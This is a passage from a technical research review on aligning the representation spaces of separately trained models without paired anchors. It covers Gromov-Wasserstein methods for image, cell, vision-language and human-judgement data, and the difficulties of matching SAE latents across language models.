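For digits and clothing, NGMA's advantage is largest when the priors differ. There, even a rotation fitted on true pairs does badly, so no method limited to rotations can do well. When the priors are the same, simpler methods are sometimes nearly as good. For digits, computing the coupling from Euclidean instead of pullback distances barely changed R@1 between models with the same prior (0.972 and 0.984), but reduced it from 0.955 to 0.146 between models with different priors.

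On faces, a rotation fitted on true pairs scored 0.990 across different priors, so the two spaces differed by little more than a rotation. Surprisingly, NGMA with a coupling from Euclidean distances failed to find that rotation and scored 0.006.

The good results come largely from Gromov-Wasserstein. On digits and clothing, NGMA's scores changed by no more than 0.02 when its coupling came from ordinary entropic Gromov-Wasserstein without the linear program. The linear program alone did worse, with an R@1 of only 0.268 on clothing with Gaussian priors.

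Accurate matching required a good map as well as a coupling. GENOT-Q, a competing method, also starts from a Gromov-Wasserstein coupling and then trains a network to reproduce it. Even with pullback distances, its R@1 never exceeded 0.09 on the image models. Syrota and colleagues find that the coupling typically matches regions correctly but mismatches individual points. NGMA's maps can correct these mismatches because they start from a rotation, which has too few parameters to reproduce them.

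Shared images helped considerably. For clothing with Gaussian priors, R@1 rose from 0.719 with no images in common to 0.854 with 5% in common and 0.986 with a third. When all the images were the same, so that only their order was unknown, NGMA scored at least 0.990 in every digit and clothing setting. Even then, Euclidean couplings reached only 0.353 for digits and 0.679 for clothing when the priors differed.

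Syrota and colleagues also tried vec2vec, and it stayed near chance in every setting even though they used the test pairs to choose the best run. This is consistent with its success on text, since they had only a few thousand images per model and vec2vec had already failed on text with 10,000 passages from one encoder.

NGMA's most compute-intensive step is calculating the pullback distances, which took 9 to 18 GPU-hours per model for digits and clothing, and about 810 for faces.

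### Faces matched to their mirror images

The averages for faces combine two very different outcomes. In 28 of 35 trials, NGMA's maps ranked the true partner first for at least 94% of the test faces. In the other seven, they did so for at most 11%.

To see what had happened in those seven, Syrota and colleagues flipped every test face from left to right and encoded the flipped images with both models. The maps had sent 90–99% of the faces to the vectors of their own mirror images. Within a single model, a face's own mirror image was the nearest flipped face only 10–12% of the time, so the models were not just confusing faces with their mirror images. The failed maps therefore aligned the two models almost perfectly, but with left and right swapped.

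Mirroring preserves pixel distances, so it would be an exact symmetry of the data if every face were as likely as its mirror image. Real photographs come close to this, and only the small remaining difference distinguishes the true alignment from the mirrored one. Among the couplings computed by Gromov-Wasserstein alone, the cost was 0.0103–0.0108 in failed trials and 0.0104–0.0106 in successful ones, so choosing the run with the lowest cost could select a mirrored alignment.

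Digits are a useful control because a mirrored 4 is not a normal digit. For one pair of digit models, the maps ranked the mirror image first less than 1% of the time. For clothing, which is often roughly symmetric, they ranked it first 16–21% of the time.

### Models trained on different cells

The image models had all learned from the same training images. Syrota and colleagues also aligned models of gene activity trained on separate sets of human lung cells. Each model had a 20-dimensional space. NGMA used 3,000 cells per model, with no cells shared between models, and was tested on finding a cell's true partner among 10,000 other cells.

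| Training cells per model | 4,900 | 9,800 | 19,600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NGMA, R@1 | 0.221 | 0.369 | 0.378 |
| NGMA with Euclidean distances, R@1 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.047 |
| Rosetta, R@1 | 0.077 | 0.141 | 0.128 |
| Neural network fitted on true pairs, R@1 | 0.363 | 0.510 | 0.624 |
| NGMA, nearest cell has the right type | 0.891 | 0.924 | 0.931 |

Even when given true pairs, a flexible map found the right cell only 36–62% of the time, so the models limit how accurate any alignment can be. NGMA's accuracy was 61–72% of that map's. NGMA was much better at finding a cell of the right type than the exact cell, which may be enough to transfer cell-type labels between models.

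The setting was still easier than aligning models from two hospitals, which would usually have different patients. The cells came from four donors, who each contributed to both training sets, so both models could learn the same differences between people. Both models also used the same 3,000 genes, so anyone with access to both could have made anchors by encoding the same cell with each model.

### Hidden layers of language models

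None of these studies matched the hidden layers of large language models. Jha et al. and Dar used final vectors for whole passages, from encoders trained to give similar texts similar vectors. That training directly shapes the distances the matching relies on. A language model's hidden layer has a separate vector for each token, which depends on the surrounding text, and next-token training does not directly shape the distances between these vectors.

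Evidence on matching models of different widths is also limited. NGMA's maps require spaces of equal dimension, and the models had 16, 20 or 32 dimensions. Dar's encoders all had 768. Jha and colleagues translated between GTE, which has 768 dimensions, and an encoder built on the language model Qwen3, which has 2,560. After 20 days of training on one GPU, R@1 among 1,024 candidates was 0.92 in one direction and 0.88 in the other. Different widths are therefore no obstacle in principle, at least for final text embeddings.

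Testing hidden layers would take little work for two models of equal width. One could run the two models on different text, apply Dar's method to the vectors from one layer of each, and score the result on a few thousand passages run through both models.

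## Does it work between vision and language, or between models and people?

A vision model and a language model share no inputs, so anchor-free matching is more necessary for them than for most of the pairs in the last section. If the distances between representations in one model still agree well enough with those in the other, Gromov-Wasserstein matching could connect the two models without any captioned photographs.

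### Ten classes at a time

Schnaus and colleagues ran their ten-class experiment, described earlier in the comparison of solvers, on 32 vision models and 27 language models. Each class was again one average vector per model. For language models, this was the average over several short texts naming the class. They tried every possible matching, so solver errors could not affect the results.

Most combinations did better than the 10% expected from guessing. With the language model all-mpnet-base-v2, the best vision model matched 80% of the classes in the photograph collection CIFAR-10. With All-Roberta-large-v1, the best one matched all ten classes in CINIC-10, which has the same classes but different photographs. The results depended heavily on the combination. For the largest models of three families, the share of classes matched correctly was:

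| Vision model | CIFAR-10, mpnet | CIFAR-10, Roberta | CINIC-10, mpnet | CINIC-10, Roberta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (trained on image–text pairs) | 20.5% | 47% | 50% | 80% |
| DeiT (trained on labelled images) | 28.5% | 59% | 10% | 40% |
| DINOv2 (trained on images alone) | 69.5% | 100% | 79% | 100% |

The kind of training mattered more than model size. Averaged over all the language models, DINOv2 was 5.3 percentage points ahead of the next-best kind of training on CIFAR-10 and 7.6 points ahead on CINIC-10.

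These experiments use no image–text pairs, but they do use labels to group the photographs by class. To avoid using labels, Schnaus and colleagues clustered the CIFAR-10 photographs and matched the cluster centres to the class names. Each photograph then received the name matched to its cluster. The best combination, DINOv2 with Roberta, named 51.1% of the photographs correctly. With DeiT the figure was 45.4%, but the same clusters would have given 84.6% if each had received its best name, so most of the errors came from the matching rather than the clustering.

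### More classes

Schnaus and colleagues used the true pairing to choose favourable classes, but accuracy still fell as they added more. Their good results below about 40 classes show that some subsets can be matched well, but a researcher without the true pairing couldn't have found those subsets and would do worse on an arbitrary set of the same size.

Zhao, Fiorucci and Ballan (2026), in *RankAlign*, ran the method of Schnaus and colleagues on all 100 classes of CIFAR-100, rather than a selected subset, and found that it matched only 15% of them. They attribute part of the failure to comparing similarity values that the two models scale differently. For example, three pairs of classes might have similarities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 in the language model and 0.6, 0.2 and −0.1 in the vision model, so that the order is the same but the values differ.

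RankAlign replaces each similarity with its rank among all $M=n(n-1)/2$ pairs of classes, divided by $M$. In the example, both lists become 1, 2/3 and 1/3. The rest of the problem doesn't change, so this is still the permutation form of Gromov-Wasserstein matching.

If the two models rank all pairs of classes identically, without ties, and there are at least three classes, the true matching is the only optimum. The objective is a sum of products of ranks, which is largest when both lists are in the same order. Only one pairing of the $M$ class pairs achieves this, and with three or more classes it determines the partner of every class. When the orders agree only partly, Zhao and colleagues show that the best-scoring matching can differ from the true one only by a relabelling that changes the rank table by at most twice the disagreement between the models. Classes with nearly identical ranks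 can therefore still be swapped.

The improvement on CIFAR-100 was large. The table gives the share of classes matched correctly, averaged over five runs. The slow solver is the one by Schnaus and colleagues that can prove a solution is optimal, and the fast one uses optimal transport.

| Classes | 50 | 70 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity values, slow solver | 77% | 42% | 15% |
| Ranks, slow solver | 98% | 91% | 79% |
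| Similarity values, fast solver | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| Ranks, fast solver | 98% | 79% | 69% |

Ranks evidently also made the search easier, since the fast solver went from useless to nearly as good as the slow one, though the full method also centres the class averages and uses the order of each class's neighbours. This fits the earlier evidence that vision and language models match better on relations than on distances. But the vision model was CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, so the 79% doesn't show how well two models match when neither was trained on the other's kind of data. Zhao and colleagues report improvements with other encoders too.

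### Random networks and raw pixels

Schnaus and colleagues also checked whether distances contain information about the true pairing. They started with correctly paired images and texts, then shuffled a growing share of the texts. The agreement between the two models' similarities fell steadily.

It also fell steadily when they replaced the vision model with a randomly initialised network or with raw pixel values, although overall agreement was lower. They suggest that related photographs share colours and backgrounds, such as the green landscape behind many animals. An untrained network roughly preserves the distances between images, so its representations of related photographs are also similar.

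The shuffling test is therefore weak evidence for shared concepts. Even a slight positive correlation between the two tables would almost always produce such a decline, but it would not make the true matching the optimum, which blind matching requires.

Schnaus and colleagues don't report how many classes an untrained network or raw pixels would match. Without that baseline, we can't say how much of the 80% or 100% comes from learned concepts and how much from colours and backgrounds. Training clearly contributes something, because accuracy on the same CIFAR-10 photographs and Roberta text vectors ranged from 47% for CLIP to 100% for DINOv2. The missing test would take little compute, since ten classes are few enough for an exhaustive search.

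### GeoWarP: single images and captions

Averaging over a class hides the differences between its photographs. Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry as a Rosetta Stone*, tried to align individual images with individual captions. They used no pairs and no class labels, and they took the images from one half of a collection and the captions from the other half, so that no image had its own caption in the data. These are independent samples, the harder of the two anchor-free settings. Their method, *GeoWarP*, works as follows:

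1. Centre the vectors of each model and scale them to length 1.
2. Draw 10,000 images and, separately, 10,000 captions. Divide each batch into 30 clusters.
3. Find the one-to-one matching between the 30 image centres and the 30 caption centres that gives the highest CKA.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thirty times. Average the products $ab^\top$ over all matched centres $a$ and $b$ to get a matrix $M$. The score $x^\top My$ is then high when image $x$ and caption $y$ lie near centres that were matched to each other.
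5. Assign images to captions one to one so that the total score is as high as possible, working in blocks of 10,000. Fit a Procrustes map to these provisional pairs.
6. Draw new batches, map the images, assign each to a caption, and refit the map. Repeat this 100 times.

If the two models have different widths, the map places the smaller space inside the larger one without changing its distances.

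The early steps come from Dar's mini-vec2vec and amount to an approximate Gromov-Wasserstein solver. Step 3 again solves the permutation form of the problem. Spreading each matched pair of clusters evenly over its members turns the result into a coupling of all the images and captions. Step 5 linearises the Gromov-Wasserstein objective at the average of these couplings and solves the resulting assignment problem, which is one round of the entropic loop without the penalty. By step 6 the method has a map, so it can compare images with captions directly. It alternates between finding the best assignment and the best rotation, which is no longer Gromov-Wasserstein.

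Clustering turned out to be essential. The researchers scored each way of starting by its *rank error*, the average share of candidates that lie closer to a mapped point than its true partner does. It is 0 for a perfect alignment and 0.5 for guessing. Without the refinement in step 6, the results were:

| Start | Two text encoders | Images and captions |
|---|---|---|
| Gromov-Wasserstein on 1,024 single points, random start | 0.455 | 0.432 |
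| Gromov-Wasserstein on 1,024 single points, spread start | 0.527 | 0.316 |
| 30 clusters, mini-vec2vec's search | 0.070 | 0.092 |
| 30 clusters, GeoWarP's solver | 0.000 | 0.076 |

This supports Dar's guess that Gromov-Wasserstein could work on clusters even though it had failed on thousands of individual passages. The solver matters too. GeoWarP uses an improved version of MPOpt, one of the solvers in the earlier ten-class comparison, instead of mini-vec2vec's local search. Refinement then reduced the error for images and captions from 0.076 to 0.020.

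### How good is the alignment?

That 0.020 is for a favourable pair, DINOv2 and the language model Qwen3-8B. Across seven vision models and three language models on the captioned photographs of MS COCO, GeoWarP's average rank error was 0.154. Mini-vec2vec's was 0.223, and vec2vec's was close to chance. CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image–text pairs, had an error of 0.0006. The test had 40,504 candidates, so with GeoWarP an average of about 6,200 ranked ahead of the true partner across all the model pairs, and about 800 for the favourable pair. With CLIP, about 24 did.

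Schnaus and colleagues used the alignment to name photographs from other collections. They mapped each photograph into the language model's space and chose the nearest class description. On average, this description was right for 47.4% of CIFAR-10 photographs. The right description was among the nearest five for 30.1% of photographs in CIFAR-100 and 26.5% in ImageNet-100, while guessing would give 5% in each. With DINOv2 and mpnet, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 69.1%, compared with 37.3% for the earlier method of clustering the photographs and matching the clusters to names.

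GeoWarP can match images and captions that come from different datasets. With images from MS COCO and captions from another dataset, the average rank error rose to 0.236. Most of the increase came from one text-encoding method, which works badly on long captions.

Because mpnet's training data included MS COCO captions, the researchers also tried Contriever, a text encoder trained on web text without them, in a demonstration that generates images. They trained an image generator on photographs alone and gave it captions through the pair-free map. They then used an automatic test to check whether questions about each caption could be answered correctly from the image. This was the case for 55% of questions with mpnet and 42% with Contriever, compared with about 25% for an arbitrary map and 84% for real photographs. The method therefore still works when the text encoder hasn't seen the captions,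 but noticeably less well.

### When does it work?

CKA between the two models predicted the outcome fairly well. Over all combinations of vision model, language model and caption collection, it explained 73% of the variance in rank error, whereas the overlap between lists of ten nearest neighbours explained only 40%. It explained 69% across 14 pairs of data types from language, medicine and the natural sciences. Some of these show where the prediction is reliable:

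| Pair | CKA | Rank error |
|---|---|---|
| Two text encoders | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| Brain scans of two people viewing photographs | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| Tissue images and gene activity | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| Gene activity and surface proteins of cells | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| Galaxy images and spectra | 0.18 | 0.57 |

All six pairs with a CKA of 0.25 or less stayed near chance. A higher CKA didn't guarantee success, because at about 0.62 one alignment was nearly perfect and another was poor. CKA also requires matched examples, so researchers can use it to explain afterwards why an alignment worked, but they can't use it to decide whether to trust an alignment when they have no matched examples.

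### What coarse alignment means for a single concept

Schnaus and colleagues describe the result as a coarse alignment. They clustered paired images and captions together, then measured how well the two models' similarities agreed between cluster centres and within a cluster, using the same number of points each time. The agreement was much better between centres. The first ten principal directions of each space captured most of the agreement, although agreement on nearest neighbours required about a hundred.

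The map therefore places a single concept near related ones but doesn't identify its exact match. A photograph of a greyhound may land among captions about dogs, but the nearest caption could easily describe another breed doing something else. A label copied from that caption would often give the right broad category but the wrong details. An average rank error also doesn't show how much the error varies between items, and without known pairs a researcher can't tell which items the map has placed well.

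Sometimes even the category is wrong. When GeoWarP aligned gene activity with another measurement of the same four cell lines, the four groups stayed separate, but it swapped two of them, so every cell in those two groups would have received the wrong label.

### Text encoders trained on several descriptions

Balestriero and LeCun showed that the text encoder's training can make a large difference. In their theory, two encoders agree better when their positive pairs are separate observations of one scene. So they trained a 109-million-parameter text JEPA on different texts about the same web image, without showing it any images. They then aligned it with DINOv2 using GeoWarP's unchanged code and settings. The scores below come from the same tests as before, which use the nearest description for CIFAR-10 and the nearest five for the other two collections.

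| Text encoder | Rank error | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA, different texts about one image | 0.018 | 86.0% | 67.2% | 64.4% |
| JEPA, altered copies of one text | 0.026 | 78.1% | 55.3% | 46.7% |
| Next-token prediction, same texts and size | 0.287 | 25.5% | 19.9% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.018 | 83.4% | 61.7% | 47.6% |
| CLIP's text encoder | 0.006 | 84.0% | 67.0% | 68.7% |

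Next-token prediction did badly at this size, but Qwen3-8B, which was also trained that way and has about 70 times as many parameters, had the same rank error as the best JEPA. Qwen3-8B was also prompted to imagine what the described scene looks like. A rotation fitted on all 82,783 true pairs had an error between 0.002 and 0.005, so the models' geometry allows a better alignment than GeoWarP finds.

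The difference between encoders was clearer on a smaller dataset. Balestriero and LeCun aligned about 15,000 photographs from Flickr with the captions of 15,000 others. With the JEPA trained on different texts, the map ranked the right caption first for 16.4% of 1,000 test photographs, compared with 0.1% by chance. None of the other encoders they tried, including CLIP's text encoder, exceeded 0.3%. Blind alignment can therefore sometimes match individual items across vision and language, not just broad categories. But the result varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 10.4 percentage points.

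The text data also included some information that came indirectly from image–text pairs, because an image captioner that uses CLIP to process images had written two of the three texts for each web image. All three 109-million-parameter encoders in the table were trained on the same texts, so the captioner doesn't explain the differences between their scores, though it may have raised all of them.

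### Why studies of people leave the anchors out

Studies of human similarity judgements have anchors but set them aside, because using them would assume the correspondence that the studies are meant to test. A small example shows how a correlation based on known labels can look better than it should. Suppose people judge three animals and three vehicles, and every animal is at distance 10 from every vehicle in both the human judgements and the model. Inside each group, the distances are:

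| Pair | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Dog, cat | 2 | 4 |
| Dog, horse | 3 | 3 |
| Cat, horse | 4 | 2 |
| Car, bus | 3 | 5 |
| Car, train | 4 | 4 |
| Bus, train | 5 | 3 |

The two sets of 15 distances have a correlation of 0.95. But the only matching with zero Gromov-Wasserstein cost swaps dog with horse and car with train between the human and the model. It matches only two of the six items correctly, though it matches all six to an item in the right category. Matching without labels therefore separates agreement on individual items from agreement on categories, while the correlation combines both into one number.

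Kawakita and colleagues applied this test to judgements of 93 colours. It matched groups of people with typical colour vision to one another, but not to colour-blind participants. In the comparison with language models described earlier, the judgements of people with typical colour vision aligned well with those of GPT-4 and less well with those of GPT-3.5. GPT-4 therefore reproduces the relations between colours in some detail, but it could have learned them from text, so the result doesn't show that it perceives colours as people do.

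Objects are a harder test, because there are more of them and they differ in more ways. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* (Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) matched human similarity judgements of 1,854 objects from the THINGS collection to the representations of vision models. It counted a match at the fine level if an object was paired with itself, and at the coarse level if it was paired with an object of the same category. Models trained with CLIP's method matched people well at both levels, while models trained on images alone matched poorly at both. The image-only models' representations still formed clusters that resembled human categories.

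This seems to conflict with the ten-class experiments, where DINOv2, trained on images alone, matched language better than CLIP did. The number of classes may explain the difference. On favourable subsets of CIFAR-100, DINOv2's accuracy fell more sharply than CLIP's as Schnaus and colleagues added classes. They suggest that learning from text helps a vision model represent fine distinctions the way language does. If so, vision models match people most closely on individual objects when they have already learned from human descriptions of images, which are a form of paired data.

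Matching a model directly to brain activity has gone less well. Schnaus and colleagues tried to align magnetic recordings of people's brain responses to words with a text encoder's vectors for the same words. The rank error was 0.498, no better than guessing, and the CKA was 0.01. The test used only 149 words, so the failure could just as easily be due to noise in the recordings as to a real difference in geometry.

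## Can single neurons or SAE features be matched this way?

In the experiments so far, each point was an input, such as a word, a passage or a photograph. Interpretability researchers often want to match features instead. For example, after labelling a latent in model A's dictionary "Arabic text", they may want to find the latent in model B's dictionary that represents the same thing. Gromov-Wasserstein could in principle do this from the two dictionaries alone, because every latent has a direction in its model's space, and rotating the space doesn't change the angles between directions.

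Searches of the literature up to December 2026 found no study that matched neurons or SAE latents across separately trained models in this way, with nothing shared between the models. The evidence is indirect and comes from studies in which the two sets being matched shared inputs or a space, and from calculations of how much can be learned from the distances between features.

### Neurons that read the same inputs

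Akash, Li and García Trillos (2022), in *Wasserstein Barycenter-based Model Fusion and Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, came closest. They wanted to merge separately trained networks by averaging their weights, which works only after one has put the neurons in matching order. Some of their networks were recurrent, which means that they read a sequence one step at a time and feed the values of their hidden units back into the same units. Let $W_{jq}$ be the weight from input $q$ to hidden unit $j$, and $H_{jk}$ the weight from hidden unit $k$ to hidden unit $j$. For one hidden layer, their objective for matching two networks is, up to constants,

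$$\sum_{j,g}P_{jg}\sum_q\left(W^A_{jq}-W^B_{gq}\right)^2+\alpha\sum_{j,g}\sum_{k,l}\left(H^A_{jk}-H^B_{gl}\right)^2P_{jg}P_{kl}.$$

The second term is the Gromov-Wasserstein cost, with the weights between hidden units in place of distances, so the whole objective is a fused problem. The table gives the merged network's accuracy on images of handwritten digits, read row by row, and on encyclopedia entries (DBpedia). An LSTM is a recurrent network with gates that control what information it keeps.

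| | Digits, RNN | Digits, LSTM | DBpedia, RNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original networks | 96.7% | 99.0% | 97.1% |
| Averaged without matching | 28.5% | 31.9% | 31.0% |
| Matched with the first term only | 29.4% | 67.7% | 42.5% |
| Matched with both terms | 81.4% | 93.3% | 55.2% |

The weights between hidden units clearly help identify them. But the objective always includes the first term, which compares weights from the same pixels or the same fixed word vectors, so the shared input layer acts as an anchor. A merged network's accuracy is also only indirect evidence that its paired neurons have the same function.

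In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) computed Gromov-Wasserstein distances between clouds of neurons, but used them only as a similarity score. They trained small digit classifiers with an extra loss that made neurons with the same preferred digit respond alike. Accuracy stayed near 98.5% and CKA with ordinary classifiers stayed at 0.976, but the Gromov-Wasserstein similarity between the clouds of neurons fell from 0.958 to 0.502. Two trained networks can therefore represent inputs very similarly while their neurons are organised differently.

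Bertram and colleagues described each neuron by its responses to a shared set of images, so they could also have paired neurons across networks by correlating those responses. In principle, the images needn't be shared. With enough images, the average similarity between two neurons' responses depends only on the distribution the images are drawn from, so one could estimate each model's table of neuron similarities from a separate sample of the same distribution. For SAE latents this would take a lot of text, because two unrelated latents that are each active on 0.1% of tokens are active together on about one token in a million.

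### Two dictionaries for one model

Even two SAEs trained on the same model often find different latents. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. For dictionaries of 131,000 latents on a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between seeds.

At that rate, about 39,000 latents have a counterpart and 92,000 don't, so the matching requires the partial or unbalanced version. The partial version takes the share to match as an input, and nobody knows that share for two different models. It is probably below 30%, since the models differ as well as the SAEs. Training one dictionary on several models at once, as *SharedSAE* (2026) does, avoids this problem but requires the same text for each model.

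The share also depends on what counts as the same feature. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) compares pairs of dictionaries from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. The dictionaries in each pair are for the same layer of the same model but differ in size or sparsity. The study matches latents by the cosine between their directions, then checks whether an evaluation would measure both at the same position in the text. Even when the cosine was above 0.90, the positions agreed only 52–60% of the time. So two latents can have almost identical directions and still respond differently to the same text.

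*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that similarity in latents' directions does not imply similarity in when they are active, or vice versa. Two SAEs can both reconstruct a model's activations perfectly and still contain a pair of latents with the same direction that are never active together, or a pair with perpendicular directions that are always active together. A Gromov-Wasserstein matching based on directions could therefore match the directions well and still pair latents with different behaviour.

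Suvorikova and colleagues also measured which latents disagree most between seeds. They defined a latent's *energy* as its mean squared activation, and compared SAEs with 3,072 and 6,144 latents on three small language models. The strongest latents, which together had half the energy, accounted for 16–29% of the mismatch between dictionaries, while the weakest, which together had a tenth, accounted for 28–40%. Researchers matching dictionaries would probably do better to start with the strong latents.

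### One latent, several partners

A latent may have more than one counterpart. In *feature splitting*, one dictionary has a single broad latent where the other has several narrow ones. Suppose A has a latent for dogs, and B has one for pet dogs and one for all other dogs. Suvorikova and colleagues analyse an idealised split, in which the narrow latents have the same direction as the broad one and divide its activations between them. If pet dogs account for 64% of the broad latent's energy, the cosines between its activations and those of the two narrow latents are $\sqrt{0.64}=0.8$ and $\sqrt{0.36}=0.6$. A one-to-one matching has to drop one of the narrow latents, but a coupling can represent the split by sending 64% of the broad latent's weight to the pet-dog latent and 36% to the other.

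*Absorption* is harder to detect. Suppose both dictionaries have a latent for countries and a latent for France. In A, both are active on the word "France". In B, the general latent is silent on "France" and the specific one represents both facts, so B's "countries" latent has an unexpected gap. If 20% of the general latent's energy in A comes from "France", the optimal coupling in Suvorikova and colleagues' model looks like this:

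| | B's "countries" (weight 0.56) | B's "France" (weight 0.44) |
|---|---|---|
| A's "countries" (weight 0.70) | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| A's "France" (weight 0.30) | 0 | 0.30 |

The entry of 0.14 is the absorbed part. In a full dictionary, the same weight could also go to thousands of other latents, so the coupling may be harder to read.

These results concern ordinary transport, where one can compute the cost of each pair directly. One can work out some consequences for Gromov-Wasserstein, but nobody seems to have tested them. Equal weights are a poor choice, because A's single latent for dogs would have only enough weight to match one of B's two. Energies are better weights, because the energies of the parts add up to the energy of the whole. Energies also require no anchors, because each model can process its own sample of similar text.

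The penalty for splitting also depends on how we measure distance, because the Gromov-Wasserstein cost penalises splitting a point unless its partners are close together. If the two narrow latents have directions with a cosine of 0.9, their squared distance is 0.2. If we measure distance by activations instead, two latents that are never active together have a squared distance of 2, the same as unrelated ones, and the penalty is ten times as large. Using directions therefore works better for splitting, but absorption changes the directions themselves. If B's "France" latent is an equal blend of two perpendicular directions, it has a cosine of 0.71 with each, and its distances to all other latents change as well.

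Dictionaries also differ in size because researchers choose the number of latents. The larger of two dictionaries may contain both narrower versions of the smaller one's latents and new ones. Computation is another obstacle, since a coupling between two dictionaries of 131,072 latents has 17 billion entries and takes up 69 gigabytes in single precision. The fast solver by Houry and colleagues would help less here, because latent directions may need hundreds or thousands of coordinates.

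### Nearly all directions are equally far apart

A more basic difficulty is that random directions in a high-dimensional space are all nearly the same distance apart. This is a calculation for random directions, not a finding about trained dictionaries. In 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between two independent random directions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{2048}=0.022$. The distance between two unit vectors is $\sqrt{2-2\cos\theta}$, so the distances average about 1.41, with a standard deviation of about 0.016, or about 1% of the average.

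If all the distances were exactly equal, the points would form a *regular simplex*, the higher-dimensional version of an equilateral triangle. Rearranging its points leaves every distance unchanged, so the distances would contain no information about which point is which. Random directions in high dimensions are close to this, and only their small departures from right angles help identify the points. If B's dictionary is an exact rotated copy of A's, the Gromov-Wasserstein objective is 0 for the true matching, but only $2\times0.016^2\approx0.0005$ for a random one-to-one matching.

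A dictionary with more than $d+1$ latents in $d$ dimensions can't be an exact simplex, because at most $d+1$ points can all be the same distance apart. The Welch bound limits how close it can come. For $n$ unit vectors in $d$ dimensions, the mean squared cosine between different vectors is at least $(n-d)/(d(n-1))$. With 16,384 latents in 2,048 dimensions, the root-mean-square cosine is therefore at least 0.021, almost the same as for random directions. The distances between latents must vary, but the bound doesn't imply that they vary in the same way in two models.

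Random directions are also a bad case for the entropic loop, which starts by comparing each point's mean distance to the others. For 16,384 random directions, these means differ by about 0.0001, so they provide almost no information for matching the points in the first round.

Real latents are less uniform, since those for related concepts tend to have similar directions. This gives the method more structure to match, but can create new symmetries. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, mention earlier findings that latents for the months form a circle in GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. If the circle were regular, the method would have the same problem as with the nine hues, and could identify each month only by its position relative to latents outside the circle.

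### How small departures could identify a feature

One cosine of 0.02 reveals almost nothing about a latent, but each latent has thousands of them. Suppose that we have already matched 5,000 latents and want to find the partner of one more. We list its cosines with the 5,000 latents in A, make the same list for every candidate in B, and choose the candidate whose list has the highest correlation with A's. For a wrong candidate, the correlation is around 0 and varies by about $1/\sqrt{5000}=0.014$. Among 16,000 wrong candidates, the highest will be about 0.055. If the true partner has a correlation of 0.10, it will usually come first, even though the two lists agree only weakly. (The cosines aren't fully independent in 2,048 dimensions, which raises the chance correlations slightly.)

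Weaker agreement requires more latents. At a correlation of 0.03, one would need about 55,000 matched latents for the same reliability.

The calculation assumes that the other latents are already matched, but Gromov-Wasserstein has to match them all at once. If only a tenth of the 5,000 pairs are right, the true partner's correlation falls from 0.10 to about 0.01, and many wrong candidates will exceed it. A solver that starts from a poor matching therefore has little information about which pairs to correct. Starting by matching clusters solved a similar problem for text encoders and might work for latents that form clear groups by topic, but I found no published test of this either.

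Lan and colleagues provide a measurement of how well the departures agree between real models. They compared pairs of language models with the same tokenizer, using published SAEs, in three steps:

1. Run both models on the same text and pair each latent in one model with the latent in the other whose activations correlate with it most.
2. Discard pairs that respond mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs whose top tokens have no keyword in common, and cases where several latents share a partner. This typically leaves about 20% of the pairs.
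3. Compare the geometry of the paired latents' directions within each model.

For a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and one of Gemma 2 9B, the rank correlation between the two tables of distances was 0.195, compared with 0.0004 for random pairs. The SVCCA score was 0.70, but SVCCA measures how well linear combinations of the main directions in the two spaces correlate, so it allows one space to be a stretched version of the other. Gromov-Wasserstein compares distances, which stretching changes, so the rank correlation is the relevant figure.

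That is well above the 0.10 in the calculation, but the comparison is probably too optimistic. Lan and colleagues used the shared text to select the 20% of pairs they kept, and those were the pairs most likely to agree. Much of the correlation could also come from broad groups. For example, all latents about time could lie near one another in both models, and the distances would then identify a latent's group but not the latent itself. But the pairing used only 22,500 tokens, so rarely active latents may have received wrong partners, which would lower the correlation.

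In the planted model from the earlier section on noise, a correlation of 0.195 would correspond to a $\sigma$ of about 2 if the disagreement were independent Gaussian noise. If the rotation were known, exact recovery would be possible up to a $\sigma$ of about 8 for a few thousand points in 2,304 dimensions, the width of the smaller model. For an unknown rotation, recovery is guaranteed only up to a $\sigma$ of 0.13, and only with many more points than dimensions. These results therefore neither guarantee a correct matching here nor rule one out.

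### Models of different width

In a model with 4,096 dimensions, the cosines between random directions have a standard deviation of 0.016 instead of 0.022, so all the departures from a right angle are smaller by a factor of $\sqrt2$. Dividing each table by its mean distance doesn't correct this, because the mean is about 1.41 in both models. Correcting it requires either subtracting the mean from the distances between different latents and dividing by their standard deviation, or replacing the distances with ranks, as Zhao and colleagues did for image classes.

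A one-to-one matching of two equally large dictionaries needs no correction, because shifting or rescaling all the distances between different latents in B doesn't change the best permutation. But dictionaries that share few latents need partial or unbalanced Gromov-Wasserstein, and there the correction matters because these versions also choose which latents to match.

With the partial version, a solver can also lower the objective by choosing nearly perpendicular latents, because any two sets of them match well in any order. It would then leave out the groups of related latents, whose distances contain most of the information.

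### Matching with a common space or common text

In practice, researchers avoid these difficulties by comparing latents directly. The layers of a transformer share a residual stream, so directions from neighbouring layers are roughly comparable. *Mechanistic Permutability* (2025) uses this to match SAE latents across layers from the SAE weights alone. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) also compares directions, and matches each latent to the one with the highest cosine similarity. It explicitly assumes that the hidden states behind the two SAEs have aligned structure, which isn't true of two separately trained models.

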